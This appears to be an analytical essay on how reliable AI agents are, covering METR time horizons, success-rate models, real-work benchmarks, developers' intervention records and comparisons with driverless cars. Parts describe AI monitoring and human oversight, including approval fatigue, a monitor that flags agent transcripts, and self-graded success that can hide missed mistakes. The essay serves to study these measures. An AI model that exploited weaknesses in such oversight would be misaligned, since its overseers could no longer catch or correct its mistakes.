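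METR's staff were also too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be 40 hours or less. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. If the estimate of a working week is about right, the horizon was at the top of that range, about 40 hours, a month before the end of the year.

### Can the trend be trusted?

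The formula treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

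Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was therefore easier to achieve, because models were crossing the flat stretch. But this can't explain why growth has recently been faster. On the revised tests, the best horizon doubled about every 5.7 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly on the flat stretch, and every 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, when each doubling was harder.

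The human times are another weak point, since METR's averages leave out people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. Horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from one another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

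An error that affects all models equally moves the forecast date only a little. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the true trend is 1.2 doublings behind, or about four months at the recent pace. An error that grows with task length would be worse. METR may have found stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

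### Software first, judgment last

Horizons differ much more between kinds of work than between ways of analysing the data. In its 2025 comparison, which also covered Tesla's driving, METR found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, science questions and mathematics contests. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or a minute or two, on tests where an agent operates websites and desktop programs. These shorter horizons were growing about as fast as the others, and METR estimated that computer use was roughly two years behind.

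Some of that gap may have come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which were involved in 75% of the failures examined in OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 75% on a corrected version of OSWorld, slightly above the 72% that people had scored on the original. The tasks are too short for this score to establish a time horizon of hours, but it does mean the 2025 ratio is out of date.

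A time horizon means little unless tasks get harder as they get longer, so the measure did not work for video. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, because finding one fact in a long video doesn't take more steps the way building a larger program does. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison.

By late 2026 the more important gap was between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which is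 much easier in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

METR keeps the same distinction when it assesses individual models. METR (2026) considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks" but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. (Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary before METR approved it.)

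METR had already noted in its 2025 comparison that the date when AI can do a whole job probably depends on the last skills to be automated. Forecasting that date from the software horizon alone is like forecasting when cars will be fully driverless from their performance on dry freeways.

### Half the time is not often enough

An agent with a 10-hour horizon fails at half of all 10-hour tasks. How short tasks must be before it almost never fails depends on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length, and there are two leading candidates for that shape.

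The first is METR's logistic curve. The second comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord supposes that a task is a chain of steps, that failing any step ruins the whole task, and that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time. Success then decays with length just as a radioactive substance decays with time:

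$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50% horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 81% of the time on two-hour tasks. The same formula gives a randomly failing car's chance of completing a route without help.

Solving each formula for $t$ gives the task length for any other success rate $p$. Under Ord's model, it is $h\log_2(1/p)$. On the logistic curve, it is the horizon halved $\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta$ times, which for 99% is $4.6/0.6$, or about 7.7 halvings. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 10-hour horizon. It also shows how long it would take for agents to reach the same success rate on 10-hour tasks, if horizons double every four months and the shape of the curve stays the same.

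| Success rate | Task length, half-life model | Task length, logistic curve | Wait, half-life model | Wait, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | None | None |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 2 hours | 7 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 47 minutes | 11 months | 15 months |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |

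So the agent that can often do a day's work is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a few minutes. Under Ord's model, each additional nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings, as it did for the cars. The waits are much shorter because a doubling takes four months here, rather than the 20 months in the driving examples. Someone who needs 99.9% reliability but assumes that a 50% horizon is enough would still expect it more than three years too early.

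The lower rows are extrapolated well beyond good data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent scores 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the others, because in the original data the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212.

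METR does publish figures for 80% reliability. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, while Ord's model would give 19 minutes and the logistic curve with the average slope would give 12. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays figures for GPT-5 from METR's report on the model, which put its horizon at 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. Ord's model would give 44 minutes at 80%, and the average logistic curve would give 28. The logistic curve is closer for GPT-5, but the comparison favors it because METR uses a logistic curve to calculate its 80% figures.

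GPT-5's results also give a reason to doubt Ord's picture of a steady risk of failure in every minute. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the risk were the same everywhere, nearly all of the tasks would have had mixed results. Much of the failure rate therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent can't do, which resemble the bad skill on a driving checklist more than they resemble random slips.

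### Asking more than once

Two agents with the same average score can therefore be very different to work with. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half, while another has an even chance at every task, so both average 50%. If each attempts every task six times, the first gets 50% of the tasks right on all six attempts, and the second gets under 2%. People can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

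GPT-5 was in between. If it had an even chance on the mixed third of its tasks, it would succeed on all six attempts at about 34% of tasks and at least once at about 66%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a wider spread on the longest tasks, succeeding reliably on 4 of 19 (21%) and at least some of the time on 14 of 19 (74%). Developers like to advertise the higher figure, and a demonstration needs only one success, but the lower figure is the relevant one for a user who won't check the result.

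*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tests how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. Its 544 questions were developed from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the upper limit of a model's ability but not the level it reaches reliably.

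The size of that drop depends on how many times each question is repeated. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row 86% of the time and ten times in a row only 74% of the time. The 86% figure alone therefore doesn't show that these models are unusually erratic. But a 3% error rate, which most people would ignore in an exam result, is serious for an agent that has to get many easy things right in one job.

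The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less there than it did with text. A developer could use these results to decide what to fix. But the exam includes only questions that somebody thought to ask, so it can reveal poor performance without ruling out worse performance on questions it omits.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability in four groups, drawing on the engineering of aircraft and other safety-critical systems. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that stops responding. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its chance of success, and safety is how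 much harm its failures cause.

They keep these separate from accuracy, since an agent may be inaccurate but dependable within its limits, like a car that always detects when it needs help. They tested 14 models on two existing benchmarks, one of questions for a general assistant and one of simulated customer service, and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in reliability.

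That finding and METR's, that 80% horizons have grown as fast as 50% horizons, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. As a model improves, it becomes more reliable at tasks it used to complete only some of the time. It also begins to complete harder tasks some of the time, so the share of work on which it is erratic can stay about the same. Users should therefore see agents become more dependable at a fixed job, but may notice little difference if they keep giving them harder ones. The 14 models are also older than those of late 2026.

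### Whole jobs

METR's tasks are less messy than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a program that can score the answer. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others in real time. These tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

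Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points at a given task length. If that trend continued, a research paper with a score of 12 would have a success rate 71 points lower than an average task of the same length, which is impossible for an agent that succeeds at the average task 50% of the time. The tests don't include work that messy. On the tasks tested, agents improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the cleaner half, which suggests that messiness delays success more than it prevents it.

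METR also tested its agents on a few real changes to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as their horizons predicted when task length was measured by the contractors' time, but worse when it was measured by the maintainers' time. By that ratio, a 10-hour horizon corresponds to tasks that take a maintainer about half an hour to two hours. METR later found that agents also succeed substantially less often when a person judges the whole result than when automated tests score it.

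The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

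Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent with GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes should complete about 27% of tasks of that length according to METR's average curve, and 11% according to Ord's. The actual result was 2.5%, between four and eleven times lower. Most of the difference presumably comes from the kind of work, because these projects involve images, video and three-dimensional models as well as software. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the result is now useful mainly as a check on what a software horizon predicted at the time.

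More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model that falls short of this standard could still be very useful to an employee.

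*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from general benchmark scores with those in OpenAI's and Google's records of research tasks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons. Some may also come from the contractor problem, since the companies' researchers know their own code and would finish in minutes what takes an outsider hours.

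A software horizon can also be too low for long, well-specified projects with clear tests. Cotra points out that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, at a time when their measured horizons were about 12 hours. The results were imperfect but better than the horizon would suggest. The same horizon can be far too high for a shorter job that a client has to like.

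| Test | What it measures | Average or worst cases | Connection to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Length of task completed at a given success rate | Average | Small check on METR's own software |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Being right every time on easy questions | Worst of several tries | Test questions |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety | Spread of results and harm from failures | Existing benchmarks |
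| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects a client would accept | Average | Past freelance projects |
| Hong | Whether work meets an employee's standard | Quality of ordinary work | Epoch's own tasks |

The two tests closest to real work measure ordinary quality, while the tests designed to find bad cases use artificial tasks. None of them is large enough to find rare failures. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model. Even if every run succeeded, the rule of three would support only the conclusion that fewer than 3 runs in 1,000 fail on similar tasks.

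## How often people still step in when agents work

A few hundred test tasks are not enough to find rare failures, but developers also have records of agents doing real work, some covering very large numbers of sessions. These records show how often an agent finishes alone and how often a person steps in, so they are AI's closest equivalent to California's disengagement reports. As with those reports, the results depend on who chose the work and what the company counted.

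### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, covers research tasks that its staff gave to agents. Agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

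The tasks are not a random sample of AI research. They are whatever people in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers, asked coding agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, describes how the company judged success. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and OpenAI dropped the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. (It updated the method for the November comparison.)

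Leaving out unclear cases can greatly distort a success rate. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The unaided rate also leaves out tasks that agents complete with help. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would mean that agents succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks when people could step in. The higher rate is the right one for deciding whether agents are worth using, but the unaided rate is still needed to judge whether they can be left alone.

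Researchers may also have changed what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the rise could come from both stronger models and better choices about what to hand over. But people may equally have become more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in early 2026. If OpenAI's researchers also began delegating harder work within each length band, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

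Converting the October rates to METR's time horizon gives 2.3 to 3.7 hours, depending on the band and on whether the conversion uses METR's curve or Ord's. That is less than a tenth of the working week that agents reach on METR's own tests. Real research is messier than those tests, and people probably step in on some tasks that the agent would have finished anyway. The speed of improvement is less certain, because since March the horizon has doubled every three to four months on METR's curve but only every seven to eight on Ord's.

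### One strong step and one weak step

The overall rate hides large differences between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The average of the two is 52%. If a project needs one task of each kind, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it finishes unaided is

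$$0.79 \times 0.25 \approx 0.20.$$

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the agent's failures at the two tasks are independent. The project would finish unaided 25% of the time if the failures coincided as often as possible, and 4% of the time if they coincided as rarely as possible. If the failures are independent, perfect monitoring would raise the rate only from 20% to 25%, while doubling the success rate on serving code would raise it to about 40%.

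The average still helps to estimate how much labour agents save. In this example a person has to help with 48% of the tasks, so if the tasks are equally large, agents take over about half of the work. But four projects in five need a person at some point, and nobody knows in advance which projects those will be.

Neither rate accounts for severity. A false alarm about a training run and a missed fault that wastes a week of computing each count as one failure.

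### Google's code and Anthropic's index

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If AI wrote 95% of the lines in every change and a person wrote the rest, AI would have written 95% of the code without completing a single change alone. The share of code written by AI is like the share of miles a car drives itself. The 12% of changes that didn't need a person to steer or contribute are closer to driverless operation, though somebody may still have reviewed them.

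A corrected variable name counts as much as a new design in the 88% figure. The figure also depends on how engineers divide their work. If they split one large change into ten small ones and a person has to help with two, the share needing a person drops from 100% to 20% without any improvement in the AI.

Google concluded in the same report that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research from end to end. Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term includes AI that only helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so his claim is compatible with people steering 88% of code changes. His claim is harder to reconcile with Google's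 conclusion that AI had not significantly accelerated its research, unless the situation changed very quickly.

To keep researchers from choosing which tasks enter the record, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, whether or not anyone had given the tasks to an agent. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, similar to the levels for cars. In August its model Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous.

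"Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, so the 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. A separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, but the two copies may share blind spots.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or a user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

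The growth was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users' trust and ambition contributed to it, and that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. That may be right, but how long an agent runs without interruption is a poor measure of its ability, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner and a stuck one keeps running.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of Claude's work), compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder took this to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often, although 9% is nearly double 5%. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users checking every action beforehand, while experienced users let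 the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

These are rates per turn, and experienced users may have longer turns. If their turns lasted twice as long as newcomers' turns, they would interrupt slightly less often per minute. They may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

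People often interrupted Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, counting only the 32% would lower their interruption rate from 9% to about 3%. A company could publish either number as its intervention rate.

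A count of interruptions also leaves out the times when the agent itself asks for help. Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. These pauses are like a driverless car's calls to remote assistants. An agent that guessed instead of asking would look more autonomous, at least until it guessed wrong.

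### Why fewer interventions can mean three things

From August to December 2025, human interventions in Anthropic's own Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. To see why such a fall is ambiguous, suppose that people intervene only when they notice a mistake. If an agent makes $N$ mistakes per session and people notice a share $d$ of them, the number of interventions is

$$I = Nd.$$

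If an agent makes six mistakes per session and people notice 90% of them, they intervene 5.4 times. Interventions fall to 3.3 per session if the agent improves and makes 3.7 mistakes. They also fall to 3.3 if people give the agent easier work on which it makes 3.7 mistakes, or if it still makes six but people notice only 55% of them. In the last case, unnoticed mistakes rise from 0.6 to 2.7 per session, even though the drop in interventions looks like progress.

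Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Among businesses and developers using Claude through Anthropic's API, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. People review even less of the work afterward. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and about 50 of those go to a person.

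In Anthropic's internal sessions, success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which is some evidence that weaker supervision isn't the whole explanation. But Claude judged the success, so a mistake that both the user and Claude missed would have counted as a success. Three more kinds of data would distinguish between the explanations.

| What changed | Unaided success on a fixed set of tasks | Mistakes later found in accepted work | Planted mistakes that people catch |
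|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent | Rises | Fall | Same share |
| Easier tasks | Unchanged | Fall | Same share |
| Weaker supervision | Unchanged | Rise | Smaller share |

Developers could use existing methods to measure how well people catch agents' mistakes and whether their interventions were needed. Thirty planted mistakes would usually be enough to distinguish people who catch 90% of mistakes from people who catch 55%. Developers could also copy an agent's files when someone intervenes and let the agent continue on the copy without the intervention, as Waymo did in simulation after its drivers took over. This should be easier for software than for cars, since there are no other drivers to simulate.

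Even a low rate can amount to thousands of actions, so a useful record would also state how much harm each one could have done. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in the sample. Its live monitor blocked only about one in 47,000 of its agents' actions in August 2026, but the agents took over a billion actions that month, so it must have blocked more than 20,000.

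Published analyses tend to leave out some rare cases. Anthropic's analysis excludes groups of actions that come from too few customers, and OpenAI left points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users off its success graph. Both rules are reasonable, for privacy or statistical reliability.

### The research intern and the researcher

OpenAI has also set two dated goals for automating its own research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he believed the company would have an AI research intern by September 2026, as The Information recalled. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as able to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, defining the intern in much the same way, as a system that "can carry out well-defined research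 tasks under human direction", including some that would take a person a few days.

This is a better forecast than most of the carmakers' dates, because OpenAI gave a month and a task length and kept the definition fairly stable. But the definition includes no success rate, so an agent that finishes one three-day task in ten would meet it. Extending October's 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks to a task of 24 working hours gives an unaided success rate of about 13% on METR's curve and 1% on Ord's. Either rate is compatible with OpenAI's claim, since an intern may have help.

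OpenAI also graded its own work. Gear Live (2026) objected that "the intern still needs a manager", but human interns need managers too. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI could have run a good test by giving the model and human interns the same tasks and asking supervisors to judge the results without knowing who had done the work.

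OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is less clearly defined. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, and an improved intern might meet that description. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, the system should generate research questions and run experiments with less supervision. Heaven quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as envisioning "a whole research lab in a data center", which would be a far greater achievement.

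Choosing what to work on is probably the biggest difference between the intern and the researcher. In September, very little of what OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities. By November this may have started to change. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI, but also credited Codex with helping generate key insights for the training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

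OpenAI's 2028 target would be checkable only if the company set the terms beforehand. Outsiders could choose 50 research areas, let the system pick its own questions and experiments in each, and log every human intervention and serious mistake. Other researchers could then compare the results with human work without knowing which was which. If the system succeeded in all 50 areas, we could say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is at least 94%, but that would be much stronger evidence than the company's own classifier can provide.

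Outsiders would also need permission to publish what they find. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent acceleration on well-defined tasks. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

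## Whether the driving record carries over to AI agents

Comparing agents with cars helps with forecasting only if the things that delayed the cars will also delay the agents. The usual argument that they will is that rare failures kept driverless cars from the public for years after the cars could handle ordinary traffic, and agents' work has rare, serious failures too. By this argument, agents should score highly on common tasks long before people can leave them to work alone.

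The driving record mostly supports the claim about cars. Google's cars completed ten 100-mile routes ten years before the public could ride in one without a driver, and about three quarters of Tesla's delay came after its cars could drive on city streets in some form. But part of the wait was spent developing abilities that early cars lacked. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Andrej Karpathy in October 2025. In his published transcript, Patel suggested that large models already have good perception and some common sense, such as knowing what to do when somebody waves traffic down another road. Putting agents into a new kind of work might then be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which Waymo did ten times in less than a year. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this ability agents would get from language models, because the models still had many gaps.

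### Good on average or good every time

In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance asked why self-driving cars seemed stuck while language and image models were improving quickly. She argued that this was mainly because benchmarks reward average performance, while driving and many other uses require a machine to match people's worst-case performance. She had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, where the language model could not generate any text and people had to approve every line of dialogue in advance.

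Vance roughly estimated how much less reliable text models are than human drivers. The US has about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. The most reliable text model she cites, from the research group Redwood Research, failed about three times in 100,000, which is 300,000 times as often as drivers make a fatal decision.

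That ratio depends heavily on what counts as a decision. As a commenter on her post pointed out, drivers can easily correct most wrong decisions by making another decision. A driver who makes a bad decision once in every 1,000, and fails to recover from one bad decision in 10 million, would have the record Vance describes. Her figure therefore depends on the time and space that roads give drivers to recover, as well as on the drivers themselves.

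Her criticism of benchmarks holds up better than her ratio. The handwriting test she mentions has only 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, so it can't measure reliability much above 99.9%. Consistency tests, such as the one in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), now catch some of what average scores miss, but they are still far too small to find one failure in a million.

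### Equal work for each nine

Karpathy rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close, but the Phoenix service didn't open until six years later. He now says he is very unimpressed by demonstrations, because a system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes the same amount of work.

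He guesses that Tesla added two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or roughly one every two years. The owners' data that METR used imply five and a half years per nine. His recollection is vague, so the difference may mean little, but both rates are slow.

Equal work doesn't have to mean equal time, however. Suppose each nine takes as much work as a team does in its first year, and the team's rate of work doubles every year. Then $n$ nines take

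$$t = \log_2(1+n)$$

years. Three nines take two years and seven take three, whereas a team working at a constant rate would need three years and seven years. Karpathy's rule describes how much work is left, and a forecaster still has to estimate how fast that work will go.

Karpathy also thinks that failures in serious software can do great harm, as they can in driving. A mistake in code that real users depend on can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. Patel had expected software failures to be less serious. He said that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to deploy if it had to meet the same standard. Karpathy replied that a programmer could easily break some important system that often.

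Scale makes such a standard harder to accept. If a service does the work of 10,000 people and makes one catastrophic mistake for every seven years of one person's work, it will make one about every six hours. Karpathy adds that driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, and that software engineering has more "surface area" than driving.

His view of the agents changed quickly. In October 2025 he said that coding agents still felt like elementary-school students. By March 2026 he had not written a line of code in months, according to Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*. Presumably he was still directing the agents and judging their work, so this is evidence about supervised use. It fits his argument about nines of reliability but also shows how useful an agent can be before it has many of them.

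### Is driving the easier problem?

In 2019, Brooks drew a different lesson from driving. He argued that an AI with all of a person's abilities could drive a car, so human-level AI can't come before a car that drives anywhere (level 5). He took Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years for such a car, which puts human-level AI no earlier than 2049. He considered this a very low bound on the date. In an author's survey of 18 experts on when human-level AI would arrive, the average answer was 2099 and Brooks's was 2200.

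The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish the date. If general AI arrived before Urmson's date for level 5 driving, it would make level 5 driving possible too, and his estimate would be wrong. The bound holds only if progress in driving is a good guide to progress in everything else.

The driving record also doesn't apply to AI that does only some of what people do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, yet there is still no level 5 car. Agents could likewise take over much of the work done on computers without learning to drive.

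The AI researcher Paul Christiano warned against treating driving as an easy problem that AI would solve years before it could do engineering. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard for a machine as doing science.

### Christiano's bets and his reply

Christiano lost about a dozen bets on driverless cars. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. When the bets came due, he thought that Phoenix might meet the terms and that San Francisco was close.

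He later thought that 30 to 40% would have been a fair estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Almost everyone he had spoken to thought even 50% was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars called it crazy. So the people building the cars may have been more cautious than their companies' public statements suggested.

His next forecast was much better. In July 2023, he expected ten of the 50 largest American cities to have a public service in about two and a half years, or around January 2026. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026. (Orlando, one of the ten, is not among the 50 largest cities, so the tenth on his terms came slightly later.)

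Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than outsiders expect, and that this applies throughout machine learning. But he doubts that reliability will hold back software engineering as much as it held back driving, because programmers can test their work, think about it and try again, while drivers make a long series of snap judgments that they can't check first.

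The value of checking depends on how good the check is. Suppose an agent succeeds on any attempt with probability $p$, and tries again until a test accepts its answer. The test accepts every right answer and a share $a$ of the wrong ones. The chance that the accepted answer is wrong is then

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p+(1-p)\,a}.$$

An agent that succeeds half the time will finish 99.9% of tasks within ten attempts if its attempts are independent and the test that checks its work never accepts a wrong answer. Each additional nine of reliability takes only three or four more attempts. A car can't retry like this, because it gets one attempt at each junction.

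If the test accepts 10% of wrong answers, though, about 9% of the accepted work will be wrong, however many times the agent tries. For 99.9% of accepted work to be right, the test could pass only one wrong answer in 1,000. With checking, then, much of the reliability has to come from the test instead of the agent. METR found that agents succeed less often when a person judges the whole result than when automated tests do, which suggests that many software tests accept far more than one wrong answer in 1,000.

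### Where driving and agent work differ

| | Driving | Agent work | Agents' wait compared with cars' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correct an error | Often a second or two | Hours or days, unless the action takes effect at once | Shorter |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a crash | People can restore a file, but not unsend an email | Shorter for most actions |
| Cost of failure | Injury or death, usually of a few people | Usually lost time, but a security hole can affect millions | Mixed |
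| Variety of tasks | One task with endless variations | Thousands of tasks, each with its own rare cases | Longer for whole jobs |
| Legal permission | Permits in places such as California | Usually none, though some rules restrict uses such as legal advice | Shorter |
| Speed of updates | New software needs safety checks, and some cars need new hardware | A new model can reach every user at once | Shorter |
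| Value of partial autonomy | Low while somebody must sit at the wheel | High, because people can use half-finished work | Shorter for use, unclear for autonomy |

Most of these differences favour agents. When Patel pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, Karpathy agreed that software is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He still expected agents to face versions of the cars' other problems, including insurance, public opposition (protesters have disabled Waymos by putting traffic cones on them) and reliance on unseen human workers.

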